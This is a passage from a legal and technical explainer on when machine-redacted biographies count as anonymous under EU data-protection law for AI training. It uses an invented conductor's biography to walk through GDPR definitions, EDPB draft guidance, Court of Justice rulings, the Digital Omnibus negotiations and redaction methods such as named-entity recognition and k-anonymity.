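# Anonymisation law and automatically redacted biographies: when masked text may be reused to train AI models

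## Personal, pseudonymised and anonymous text

Anonymisation means processing information about people until nobody can realistically work out whom it concerns. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, applies only to personal data. Anyone who uses personal data must have one of the legal grounds listed in Article 6, be open with the people concerned, avoid reusing the data in ways that conflict with the original purpose, and be able to show that they have done all this. None of these duties apply to anonymous information.

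Developers of language models care about the boundary between personal and anonymous text because they need very large quantities of text, much of which is about people. Biographies are an extreme case because they consist almost entirely of facts about one person. Software can hide the names, places and dates in a large collection quickly and cheaply, but text without names is not necessarily anonymous in law.

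The most recent official guidance on that question is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the data-protection authorities of the member states. The EDPB adopted the text as a draft on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calls it the first major update to European anonymisation guidance in over a decade. Such guidelines do not bind the courts, but the authorities that make up the EDPB investigate breaches and impose fines.

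### An invented biography

Ilse Marr does not exist, but her biography is of a kind familiar from concert programmes and encyclopaedias:

> Ilse Marr, born in Tarvik in 1961, conducted the Tarvik Chamber Orchestra from 1994 to 2011. She studied under Jonas Reed, left her post after treatment for epilepsy, and now teaches at the town's music school.

Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, personal data means "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a human being, not a company, and the "data subject" is the person the information relates to. The information can be public or trivial, so a birthplace counts as much as a diagnosis. A person is identifiable if someone can pick them out, directly or indirectly, for example by a name, a number or factors specific to their physical, economic, cultural or social identity.

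Both sentences of the biography meet the definition. The first gives Marr's name, birthplace, year of birth, job and the dates she held it. The second refers to her only as "She", but anyone who has read the first knows who she is, so her studies, illness and present work are also information about an identified person. A colleague at the music school could probably identify her from the second sentence alone.

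The words about epilepsy fall under stricter rules. Article 4(15) defines data concerning health as personal data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health, including through the care they received. Article 9(1) prohibits processing such data unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies. The same prohibition covers data on ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership and sexuality, among others, and lawyers call the whole group special category data. The EDPB cites a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, under which a mixture of special category and ordinary personal data counts entirely as special category data if the holder cannot process the parts separately. A developer who feeds the whole paragraph to a model would struggle to argue that the words about epilepsy were processed separately.

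"She studied under Jonas Reed" is also a fact about Reed, who taught her, so he is a second data subject in a biography of somebody else. The EDPB uses the word "record" for everything in a dataset known to relate to the same individual, so a corpus about musicians might hold a record on Reed that consists only of single clauses from the biographies of his pupils. His name also helps to identify Marr. According to the EDPB, the details that identify a person may concern other people, groups or objects connected with them. Somebody who knows that Reed had four pupils, and that one of them became a conductor, needs little more to identify her.

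### Does the text relate to a person?

According to the EDPB, information is personal data if it relates to a natural person and that person is identified or identifiable. If it fails either condition, it is anonymous.

Information can relate to a person by its content, its purpose or its effect. It relates by content when it describes the person, as a medical record, an employee file or a biography does. It relates by purpose when it is mainly about a thing, an organisation or another person, but somebody uses it, or is likely to use it, to evaluate, treat or influence the individual. The EDPB's examples are the value of a house, when a tax office uses it to set the owner's taxes, and the service record of a car, when an employer uses it to judge the mechanic. Information relates by effect when its use could affect a person's rights and interests, even though nobody collected it with that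 person in mind. For example, a taxi company may collect the positions of its cars to plan routes, but the same data show when a driver takes a break.

Most sentences in a biography relate to the person because of their content. Purpose and effect matter for peripheral text, which a redactor is least likely to check. For example, the collection might also hold a page on the orchestra with the sentence "The orchestra lost a third of its subscribers between 2005 and 2010." That sentence is about an organisation and names nobody, but it relates to Marr when a music school uses it to decide whether to renew her contract.

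According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that personal opinions necessarily relate to the individuals who hold them. A biography that quotes a critic on Marr's Bruckner therefore contains data about the critic as well as the conductor.

### Is the person identifiable?

According to the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. This does not require a name. The draft gives the example of people on a street seen through a camera. Several wear black suits and several are walking dogs, but only one is doing both, and the combination identifies that person.

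Marr's biography works in the same way. There are many conductors, and many people born in Tarvik, but only one person conducted the Tarvik Chamber Orchestra from 1994 to 2011. Her full name is a direct identifier, a detail that picks out one person by itself. The job, the orchestra and the years are quasi-identifiers, which pick out one person in combination. A text with every direct identifier removed can still be obviously personal, and the EDPB lists such datasets among the simple cases that need no further analysis.

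Recital 26 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the regulation's articles, sets out how much effort to assume someone would make to identify a person. It also describes anonymous information, which has no article of its own. The test covers all the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, whether by the holder of the data or by somebody else. Cost, time and the available technology all affect what is reasonably likely. The EDPB, following the Court of Justice, adds that the chance of identification must be insignificant in reality but does not have to be zero.

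Identifiability is therefore a matter of likelihood, which can differ from one holder of a text to another, so the same text may be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. This is called the relative approach.

### Published facts and dead subjects

Marr's biography would still be personal data even if everything in it were already on the orchestra's website. Article 4(1) contains no exception for public information, and Recitals 6 and 7 mention the growing habit of making personal information public as one of the developments that call for stronger protection. In *OC v Commission*, which the EDPB uses as its first example, the Court of Justice considered whether a published press release contained personal data. It held that the assessment had to include what investigative journalists could find out, since they were among the intended readers.

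Publication also makes anonymisation harder. The EDPB starts from the assumption that anyone may be able to access publicly available data. If the original biography stays online, someone can search for it and use it to fill in the details masked in the copy.

The GDPR does not apply to the personal data of deceased persons, though Recital 27 lets member states make their own rules. *Recital 160*, reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, applies the regulation to historical and genealogical research but not to the dead people whom such research is mostly about. This exclusion may do more than any other to reduce how much of a biography collection the GDPR covers. A biographical dictionary that includes only dead people falls almost entirely outside the GDPR, subject to whatever national law adds.

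Text about a dead person can still contain personal data about living relatives, pupils and colleagues. Suppose that Reed died in 1998. The statement that he taught Marr is then no longer his personal data, but it is still hers, even in a biography of Reed. A sentence reporting that a dead composer had a hereditary disease is about the composer by content. On the EDPB's reasoning, it also relates to the composer's daughter by effect if there is a concrete possibility that someone will treat her differently because of it, even if it never mentions her.

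Masking the years in a biography also removes evidence of whether its subject is alive, so anyone who wants to set the dead aside should do it before masking. Marr, born in 1961 and still teaching, stays in the living group. When someone has a birth year and no recorded death, the cautious assumption is that they are living.

### Controllers and processors

The GDPR assigns duties to people and organisations according to their role. The controller decides why and how to process personal data (Article 4(7)). A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf (Article 4(8)). The owner of a collection of biographies who decides to mask it and train a model on it is a controller. A company that runs the masking software on the owner's instructions is a processor.

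The owner might send only the masked copies to a contractor, who has never seen the originals, to train the model on the owner's instructions. Under the EDPB's draft, the contractor would have to judge the text from the owner's position, because it is working for the owner. If the owner can tell that a masked text is about Marr, the text is personal data for both of them. The EDPB reasons that controllers could otherwise escape the law by outsourcing. In its contrasting example, a hospital passes extracts from patient records to an independent research institute, which decides for itself what to do with them and never sends them back. The institute may judge the extracts from its own position. By the same logic, an AI company that received masked biographies to train a model for its own purposes might judge them from its own position too.

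### The masked version

An automatic redactor is a program that searches a text for stretches of certain types, usually the names of people, places and organisations, along with dates, and replaces each with a blank or a label. Redactors differ a good deal in how they find those stretches and in what they put in their place. With people, places, organisations and years as its targets, and supposing it makes no mistakes, a redactor turns the biography into this:

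> [PERSON], born in [PLACE] in [YEAR], conducted the [ORGANISATION] from [YEAR] to [YEAR]. She studied under [PERSON], left her post after treatment for epilepsy, and now teaches at the town's music school.

The redactor replaced seven details with labels, but the text still describes a woman who conducted an ensemble for a limited period, left because of epilepsy, and teaches at a music school in a town. "Music school" remains because it is a description, not a name. The epilepsy remains because the redactor targeted details that identify people, and a diagnosis shared by millions does not look like one. Anyone who still recognises Marr will therefore learn the most sensitive fact in the biography.

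Making this masked version was itself processing, which under Article 4(2) includes altering data. The owner therefore needs a legal ground under Article 6 for the masking and, because epilepsy is health data, an exception under Article 9(2). The EDPB lets the controller presume that the ground for the earlier processing also covers the masking if the masking is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes. An owner who collected the biographies for a concert archive and now masks them to train a language model cannot rely on that presumption.

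### What the result may be in law

The masked text is anonymous if nobody whose position matters has a realistic way of recognising Marr or Reed in it. The EDPB's draft sets out the three criteria usually used to check this, which take some work to apply to prose. If the text passes, data protection law allows the developer to train on it, keep it indefinitely and share it without telling anyone, but copyright is a separate question. The EDPB still expects the controller to keep records of how it anonymised and tested the data. If better technology or newly available information later makes identification more than insignificantly likely, the text becomes personal data again, and the controller is responsible for what it does with the text from then on.

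A pseudonymised text can be tied to a person only with additional information, which someone keeps separately and protects. For anyone who has that information, the text remains personal data, and training on it needs a legal ground like any other use. According to Recital 28, pseudonymisation can reduce the risks to people and help controllers meet their obligations. Under Article 6(4), it is also one of the safeguards to weigh when a controller wants to use data for a new purpose, as is often the case when someone who collected biographies for readers wants to train a model on them.

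Finally, the text may simply be personal data with some details missing, a common worry with machine-masked biographies. The redactor may have overlooked a name, or the details it left may be enough to identify Marr. The whole regulation then applies, including Article 9. Masking still helps the owner comply with Article 5, which requires controllers to limit personal data to what their purpose needs, because a model can learn how biographies read without learning Marr's name. But the owner may not present the text as anything other than personal data. The EDPB tells controllers to avoid words such as "anonymous" and "de-identified" for data in which people are still identifiable.

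### Masked text without a key

Masked text is not always pseudonymised in the sense of Article 4(5) of the GDPR. Under that definition, a controller processes data so that nobody can attribute them to a specific person without additional information, and keeps that information separately, under technical and organisational measures that prevent such attribution. In the standard case, a hospital replaces each patient's name with a code and locks away the table that matches codes to names.

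The masked biography contains no code, because "[PERSON]" stands for Marr at one point, Reed at another, and somebody else in the next biography. If the owner has deleted the originals, there is no table linking masks to names either. An old concert programme, a newspaper archive or a neighbour's memory could still lead back to Marr, but nobody is keeping those sources separately or protecting them, so the condition in Article 4(5) fails. The text is therefore anonymous unless those sources make recognition realistic, in which case it is personal data without the legal benefits of pseudonymisation.

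If the owner keeps the originals, as most owners will, the originals serve as a key, because comparing them with the masked copies restores every name. Whether the masked copies count as pseudonymised then depends on how strictly the owner separates the two sets and who has access to both. Storing them in adjacent folders would not be enough.

Some lawyers classify masking as pseudonymisation. Thomas Helbing's *Pseudonymization (Article 4(5) GDPR)*, a practitioner's commentary, treats the German rule on airline passenger records as a special form of it. Under that rule, certain identifying elements must be hidden after six months, but the authority can still restore them in cases the law allows. The commentary also counts encrypted data as pseudonymised because a key makes them readable again. Both examples support the narrower reading, since in each someone holds the means to reverse the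 process.

The label matters more since *EDPS v SRB*, the 2025 judgment that also dealt with opinions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, and the dispute concerned pseudonymised data that it passed to a third party. The court held that such data are not always personal data for the recipient. Mondaq's *It's Nothing Personal*, a legal commentary, suggests that this may change how far businesses can go when they train AI models on data that appear de-identified. But the ruling depended on the sender having the key and the recipient lacking it. Recipients of masked biographies may be able to identify people without a key if those people's lives are documented on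 the web.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would have amended, among much else, the definition of personal data in Article 4(1). Data would not necessarily have counted as personal even if someone could use them to identify an individual, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The member states resisted this change. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, reported on a September draft that left the definition alone but stated that pseudonymised data are not personal data for an organisation unable to identify the individual. The position they agreed in October also keeps the definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance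 but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot begin until it has its own position, and meanwhile the 2016 definitions remain in force.

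## Deciding whose ability to identify people counts

Whether the masked biography of Ilse Marr is anonymous depends on whose ability to identify her counts. The owner of the collection can find her name by comparing the text with the original. A colleague at the music school may recognise her from the epilepsy and the teaching job. A stranger in another country learns only that a woman conducted an ensemble and fell ill.

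The EDPB uses the term "relevant entities" for the people and bodies whose ability to identify someone counts, and finds them by asking for whom the data are meant to be anonymous. An owner who anonymises biographies for its own use must judge whether they are anonymous from its own position. An owner who releases them for others to use independently should generally judge this from the position of those who will have access. The assessment leaves out people who cannot access the text and are unlikely to receive it from anyone who can.

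The knowledge of people who will never see the corpus can still count. If Marr's neighbour is one of them, nobody has to judge whether the neighbour could identify Marr from the text, but a recipient might find out who used to conduct the town's orchestra by asking the neighbour. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) similarly argues that even if people's relatives cannot access a genetic dataset, the relatives' own genetic information might still be used to identify somebody in it.

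The EDPB relies heavily on five Court of Justice judgments, each about information that someone could link to a person only with outside help.

### Information in somebody else's hands

In *Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the German politician Patrick Breyer objected to federal government websites logging visitors' internet addresses. The addresses changed from one connection to the next, so only a visitor's internet provider could match an address to a customer. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the identifying information need not all be in one person's hands. The test was whether the website operator had a realistic way of combining its logs with the provider's records. German law did not let the provider give the operator a customer's identity directly, but after a cyberattack the operator could go to the authorities, who could obtain it. Subject to checks by the German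 court, this legal channel made the addresses personal data for the operator.

The EDPB concludes that whenever the law gives someone access to additional information, that access is a means reasonably likely to be used for identification. Readers of masked biographies may have such access too. For instance, if the unnamed ensemble belongs to a town, anyone who guesses the town could file a freedom-of-information request for a list of the ensemble's past conductors.

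*Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel v Scania* (2023) extended the reasoning to the party that supplies the data. An association of German parts dealers wanted the truck maker Scania to give its members vehicle data, including vehicle identification numbers. Each number identifies a truck, but the registration certificate shows it beside the holder's name and address. The court held that the number is personal data for a dealer who can reasonably link it to a person. It is then indirectly personal data for the manufacturer too, even if the manufacturer could not make the link itself. An archive that inherited masked biographies without the originals, and could identify nobody in them, would be in a similar position if it passed them to a music historian who could reasonably identify the people described.

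*IAB Europe* (2024) concerned an association that ran a standard under which websites store each visitor's consent choices as a short string of characters. The association argued that it could not link a string to anybody. The court held that the strings were personal data because someone could combine them with an identifier such as an internet address, and because the association's members had to give it, on request, the information it needed to identify people. On that reasoning, a consortium that coordinates the masking of its members' biographies cannot treat the masked copies as anonymous if its rules entitle it to demand the originals, even if it never stores them.

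### A press release that named nobody

The closest precedent for a masked biography is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024* (2024), usually known as *OC v Commission*. The appellant, a Greek researcher in nanotechnology and related fields, had led a project at Aristotle University in Thessaloniki, in a laboratory run by her father, with a European grant of up to €1,128,400. The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, investigated the spending and issued a press release on 5 May 2020 that named neither her nor the university. It described a "promising young scientist" in Greece whose father worked at the same university, a grant of around €1.1 million, and a network of more than 40 researchers. In the release, OLAF accused her of depositing cheques made out to those researchers in accounts she controlled.

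A German journalist worked out the identity of a woman described in a press release and published her name on Twitter. She sued for compensation and lost in 2022 in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. The court held that an average reader had to be able to identify her from the press release itself. It did not count the journalist as an average reader because he specialised in investigating science and already knew about her background.

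The Court of Justice rejected this reasoning. It held that identifying someone indirectly always involves adding information from outside the text, and that it does not matter whether that information comes from the text's author or from somebody else. It also held that the General Court was wrong to distinguish journalists from average readers, because an investigating authority writes press releases especially for journalists.

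The court then considered two groups of readers. People in her scientific field who knew her career could identify her from the combination of her gender, her nationality, her father's occupation, the size of the grant and the location of the host institution. Readers who had never heard of her could consult the funding agency's website, which described about 70 projects hosted in Greece, and combine it with other internet searches. The court did not consider that effort disproportionate, particularly since an accusation of fraud prompts readers to investigate. She did not have to prove that any colleague had recognised her, because the law only requires a person to be identifiable. For the same reason, the journalist's success did not settle the matter by itself, and the court still had to examine how identifiable she was.

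Marr's masked biography, like the press release, omits the name and keeps the outline of a career, but it gives a stranger less to search with. The press release kept the country and the size of the grant, and a reader could look both up in a public list. The redactor removed Marr's town, orchestra and dates, so a stranger would not know which orchestra's list of former conductors to check. The owner could narrow the search, however, by publishing the corpus as "biographies from the concert archives of" a named region. That may leave only a few dozen orchestras to check, fewer than the 70 projects that the court thought manageable.

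Readers who know the music scene are harder to exclude. A musician from the town's orchestra who reads that a female conductor left after treatment for epilepsy and now teaches at the local music school can identify her without any research. The court's reasoning about the researcher's colleagues applies to that musician almost unchanged. The cases differ more in how interested readers are, since few people would try to identify the subject of an uneventful musical biography, while OLAF had announced a fraud. Readers' interest is also why the EDPB treats investigative journalists as particularly relevant for people who are, or soon will be, in the public eye. In a mixed collection, readers will try harder to identify politicians and people caught up in scandals than to identify Marr.

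### Coded comments sent to a consultant

*European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025) shows how far the relative approach can help someone who receives a text without the key. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment, the Single Resolution Board (SRB) invited the shareholders and creditors of the failed Banco Popular to prove their identity and then comment through a seven-question online form. It received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people. Software gave each comment a random 33-digit code, and the staff who read the comments could see neither the identity documents nor the key that connected codes to people.

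After removing duplicates and sorting the rest, the SRB passed 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had valued the bank and now had to respond to criticism of its valuation. A few Deloitte staff read them on a dedicated secure server. Each comment carried a code that only the SRB could link to a person. Several participants complained that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them in 2020 and reprimanded the SRB.

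The General Court annulled that decision in April 2023, partly because the EDPS had not examined whether the comments were personal data from Deloitte's point of view. On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set that ruling aside. According to its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), it kept the relative approach because pseudonymisation can effectively prevent people other than the controller from identifying anyone.

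The SRB still had a duty to inform people. That duty is owed by a controller to the people whose data it collects, so the court judged it from the SRB's position at the time of collection. The SRB knew then who the participants were, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. Under the relative approach, the GDPR may therefore not apply to a recipient of data even when it still applies to the sender.

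According to the official notice of the ruling, *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the court sent the dispute back to the General Court, which must follow the higher court's reading of the law.

The facts of the case favoured Deloitte more than they would favour most recipients of biographies. Deloitte received short answers to questions about a bank valuation. These answers probably contained few details of anyone's life, so Deloitte had little to search for without the key.

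### The dispute over the relative approach

EU institutions took opposite sides in the SRB case, with the European Commission intervening in support of the SRB and the EDPB in support of the EDPS. The case for the relative approach starts from the wording of the GDPR, since a test based on the means someone is reasonably likely to use makes little sense unless it is clear whose means are in question. Under a strict rule, Deloitte would hold personal data merely because a key existed in Brussels, and would owe legal duties to people it had no way of finding. Organisations would also have less reason to strip out identities before sharing data, because the recipient's obligations would be the same either way.

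Opponents object that protection then depends on assessments that the people concerned never see. A recipient may wrongly decide that it cannot identify anyone and stop applying the GDPR. The EDPB accepts the relative approach in its 2026 draft but acknowledges that an assessor may conclude that data are anonymous only because it does not know what some relevant entity can do. Controllers who worry about this can use the EDPB's simplified assessment, in which they ignore differences between entities and check whether anyone could identify the people. Text that fails this assessment is not necessarily personal data, because the legal standard remains the relative one.

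The court has settled the principle, and *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (Chiara, 2025) presents the judgment as confirming it. How far a recipient may assume that it cannot identify people is still an open question.

### What makes a means reasonably likely

The Court of Justice has mostly defined reasonably likely means by what rules them out. A means does not count if the risk of identification is insignificant in reality because identification is impossible in practice, because it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or because the law forbids it. The EDPB adds a list of objective factors that bear on whether an entity has a means available and is likely to use it:

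- The properties of the text, including how unique, accurate and precise each record is. "Conducted an orchestra for seventeen years" narrows the field more than "worked in music".
- The context of the release, including whether effective and permanent restrictions on access exist.
- The additional information that would identify someone, and how likely the entity is to obtain it. For biographies this is often an encyclopaedia page or a newspaper archive.
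- The cost and time needed to obtain that information.
- The technology available at the time, along with developments that are reasonably foreseeable.

Means can also combine across several parties. In one of the EDPB's examples, a controller finds that a certain technique would identify the people in its data and knows that its business partner cannot perform it. The partner could easily hire someone who can, so the technique still counts as the partner's own means. A publisher with no technical staff therefore cannot plead its lack of skill if a contractor could run the search for it. (How well such searches work on masked text is a matter for testing.)

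The EDPB cautions against relying on lack of motivation, because motives are hard to prove and change over time, and because people sometimes identify others by accident. This weakens the argument that nobody would bother to identify a provincial conductor, since a reader may come across a matching concert programme. The EDPB does let the assessor weigh the value of an identification against the effort and risk. Marr's epilepsy might be of value to an insurer or a hostile former colleague, even if her teaching job is not.

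The EDPB assumes that people generally obey the law, so a legal ban on a means of identifying people can take that means out of consideration. The assumption can fail if there is evidence of weak enforcement, gains that outweigh the penalties, poorly protected data, or earlier breaches in comparable situations. In the draft's most relevant example, a media company wants to share data with a public authority while keeping the source material on its own servers. The law forbids the authority to break into those servers, so the company concludes that the data are anonymous for the authority. But hackers have already broken into the systems of this and other media companies, and the company's security is out of date. Hackers who intercepted the shared data could probably also reach the source material, so the data would not be anonymous for them. The company decides to upgrade its security before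 testing again whether the data are anonymous.

According to the EDPB, a contractual ban on re-identification does not amount to a legal one, even when it binds the parties. They can later revise or disregard it, so the EDPB accepts such terms only as a complement to technical measures, and asks whether those measures are reliable, verifiable and enforceable. A contract also binds only the people who signed it. If a researcher promises not to identify anyone and then loses a laptop containing the data, the promise does not bind whoever finds the laptop. A licence term forbidding re-identification is weaker still when the dataset's owner does not know who has downloaded the files.

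Text that is anonymous for one recipient can also become personal data because of who might receive it next. Drawing on the SRB and Scania judgments, the EDPB sets two conditions. It must be reasonably likely that the entity can transfer the data to a third party, and it must be impossible to rule out that the third party has means reasonably likely to be used to identify the people. If both hold, the data are personal for the transfer and for the third party's later processing. They also become personal, indirectly, for the entity that passed them on, even if it could not identify anyone itself.

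Suppose a linguistics institute receives the masked biographies, has no way of recognising Marr, and plans to publish the corpus alongside its research paper. Once the corpus is on the web, her former players can read it. The institute then holds personal data, because those players know enough to recognise her. An owner who sends the corpus to the institute therefore has to ask what the institute intends to do with it.

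### Four arrangements for a masked corpus

The same masked biographies can be anonymous under one arrangement and personal data under another, so the owner should choose the arrangement before investing much in masking.

The hardest standard applies to a *public download*, because the owner cannot choose the readers. They include journalists, companies that trade in personal data, and the subject's own colleagues, so in effect the best-informed reader sets the standard. Given *OC v Commission*, the masked version of Marr's biography is hard to defend as anonymous in a public download, because people in her profession could recognise her without effort. The owner also cannot correct a mistake, because it cannot recall copies that others have made. The EDPB's simplified assessment suits this arrangement well, because ignoring the differences between readers loses little when anyone may read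 the text.

With a *vetted research partner*, the owner need only consider one institute and the people likely to obtain the text from it. The risk depends on the partner's knowledge, since musicologists who specialise in regional orchestras may recognise half the people in the collection, while computational linguists on another continent may recognise nobody. The SRB's arrangement with Deloitte is a useful model, with a dedicated server, a short list of named staff and no access to the originals. For biographies, the owner would need further safeguards, such as keeping the server off the internet, since anyone with a search engine can look up the details that remain. It would also have to rule out publication of the corpus and plan for theft, and a contract would help with these measures but could not replace them.

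Even if the text is anonymous for the partner, it remains personal data for an owner who keeps the originals. The owner needs a legal ground for sharing it and should expect to tell the people concerned who receives it. The SRB case concerned data that people had supplied themselves, but biographers usually gather their facts elsewhere. In that situation, Article 14 of the GDPR requires informing people about the use of their data, including who receives it, unless informing everyone would take disproportionate effort.

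When a contractor acts on the owner's instructions, the owner's ability to identify people counts, even if the contractor cannot identify anyone. If the owner can identify them, the contractor has a processor's duties, such as keeping the data secure and reporting breaches to the controller. If the contractor starts using the biographies to improve its own products, it becomes a controller for that use because it has chosen the purpose itself. Its own ability to identify people would then count, but it would already have received personal data from an owner who may have had no right to supply them for that purpose.

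The answer is clearest when the owner uses the masked copies in-house and keeps the originals. The owner can open the originals and identify everyone, so the masked copies are personal data for the owner. Separating the training team from the staff who hold the originals does not change this. The SRB staff who read the comments could not see who had written them, but the SRB still held the key. This separation does reduce the harm if the training team leaks the copies.

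Deleting the originals makes a difference only if the owner cannot easily get them back. A concert society that destroys the sole copies of its unpublished biographies can no longer compare the masked text with them, although its staff may remember some of the subjects. A company that collected its biographies from the web can find most of them again soon after deleting its copies.

The owner must also guard the originals against leaks. If anonymity depended on keeping them confidential, a theft may turn the text a recipient holds back into personal data. The EDPB expects the organisation that suffered the incident to assess whether it must notify the authority and the people affected.

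### The attempt to rewrite the definition

The Commission tried to write the relative approach into statute with the Digital Omnibus of November 2025. Its amendment to Article 4(1) provided that information would not be personal for an entity that could not identify the person with the means it was reasonably likely to use, and would not become personal for that entity merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The second rule departed from the court's reasoning in the Scania case. Under that rule, the linguistics institute could have published the masked biographies without holding personal data, even though Marr's former players would recognise her at once.

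The proposal also contained an Article 41a, which would have let the Commission adopt implementing acts (binding rules it makes itself) on when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain entities.

The EDPB and the EDPS opposed both changes in a joint opinion of 11 February 2026. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they argued that a definition should state what personal data are instead of what they are not, and that the negative wording would probably increase legal uncertainty. They also objected to letting the Commission decide what no longer counts as personal data, since that decision affects how far the GDPR applies. White reports that the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, argued that the changes would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

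The member states in the Council of the EU deleted the new definition and Article 41a in their first compromise text. Agence Europe, in *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*, judged that this effectively ended the Commission's plan to reopen the regulation. The digital-rights network EDRi welcomed the deletions in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, called the change a step in entirely the wrong direction.

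The Council of the EU replaced the deleted provisions with a new Article 29a on pseudonymisation. According to the Council's explanatory note, the article would move wording from Recitals 26 and 28 into the binding text, including the test of means reasonably likely to be used. It would also require the EDPB to issue an opinion on how to apply pseudonymisation, which would give data-protection authorities the task the Commission had wanted.

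In June 2026 the Council's presidency added a paragraph on passing pseudonymised data to a third party who has, or can obtain, reasonably likely means of identifying the person. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, presents this as a clarification. The paragraph addresses onward transfer, a problem that the Commission's wording would have removed from the definition.

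Some critics find the result too timid. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published on the regulatory policy site Truth on the Market, complained that the relative test now survived only in Recital 27a, which is not binding in the way an article is. Under the recital, controllers and processors would assess identifiability by their actual technical, organisational and legal capabilities. The piece welcomed the word "actual" as a check on the tendency to count purely hypothetical ways of identifying people.

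Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. He writes that Germany's objections concerned cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment. The position also contains separate provisions on AI training.

The agreed changes would probably make little difference to someone with a masked corpus, because Article 29a deals with pseudonymised data and masked biographies often fall outside that category. The four arrangements would lead to much the same results under the Council's wording as under the court's judgments.

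The European Parliament had no position when Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reported on the Council's text on 25 October. Rudl expected one in February 2027, too late for the EU's heads of government, who had asked for agreement on all pending omnibus packages before the end of 2026. In December, Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament's negotiations had paused after disagreements inside its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party. The Nordic business federations meanwhile proposed seven amendments.

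## Choosing what to mask and how

Once the owner of a collection knows who will receive the masked text, it has to decide which details to remove from each biography and what to replace them with. The redactor that processed Ilse Marr's biography made both choices mechanically. It replaced 11 of the 36 words with labels but left the outline of her career and her illness. The surviving phrase "the town's music school" even suggests that she stayed where she had worked.

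Researchers have tried to improve on this by looking for identifying details that do not resemble identifiers, and by leaving unmasked the details that nobody could use to find the person.

### Recognising names, places and dates

Most redactors find the words to mask by named-entity recognition (NER). A neural network learns from text in which people have marked the names. It then uses the surrounding words to classify each word in a new text as part of the name of a person, place or organisation, part of a date, or none of these. It can recognise "Tarvik" as a place even if the name never appeared in its training text, because the word follows "born in". Microsoft offers such a service in its Azure cloud and publishes a similar open-source tool, Presidio. The method is cheap and needs no information about the people in the texts.

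It misses whatever is not a name or a date, which in Marr's case includes her sex, profession, illness and present work. *Unsupervised Text Deidentification* (Morris, Chiu and colleagues, 2022) measured how often people can still be identified from such details. The researchers trained neural networks to match Wikipedia biographies to the fact boxes beside them, which they call profiles, choosing from 728,321. Removing all named entities from 1,000 biographies took out 27% of the words, yet at least one of the networks still picked the right profile in 80% of cases. The figure would probably be lower for a redactor that also masks years, because the recogniser in the study had no category for dates. But when the researchers instead removed every word that also appeared in the person's profile, the networks still identified 32% of the people.

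Labels also make the text harder to read. In *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024) had three people rate the fluency of 100 masked celebrity biographies on a scale from one to five. The versions masked by Azure averaged 2.1, and versions rewritten by a language model averaged about 3.7. Unless the redactor numbers its labels, a reader also cannot tell whether [PERSON] refers to a conductor or to her teacher.

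### k-anonymity in tables and in text

Masking by type does not depend on how many people a text could describe. The oldest formal method that takes this number into account is k-anonymity, which Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney introduced for tables in 1998.

Suppose a conservatoire publishes a table of former students that omits their names but lists each student's sex, year of birth, home town and any illness. The first three columns are quasi-identifiers. The table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k rows. With k = 5, somebody who knows Marr's sex, birth year and home town finds at least five matching rows and cannot tell which is hers. If a combination is too rare, the conservatoire can generalise it, for example by replacing 1961 with "the 1960s", or delete the values.

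This protects a person's identity better than their private information. If all five matching rows list epilepsy, the reader learns that Marr has it without knowing which row is hers. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) points to this weakness and adds that later research found remedies for tables, while free text remains much harder to protect.

Text is harder because it has no columns. Any phrase can act as a quasi-identifier, and hardly any two biographies contain the same phrases, so a rule that demanded five matching texts would delete almost everything. Researchers therefore count the people who fit a text instead of the texts that match each other. Let P(t) be the set of people known to have detail t. A text that keeps the details t₁ to tₙ meets the standard if

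|P(t₁) ∩ P(t₂) ∩ … ∩ P(tₙ)| ≥ k,

that is, if at least k people have all of those details. The difficulty lies in finding P, since nobody has a complete register of who was born where and who has done what.

### Choosing masks from background knowledge

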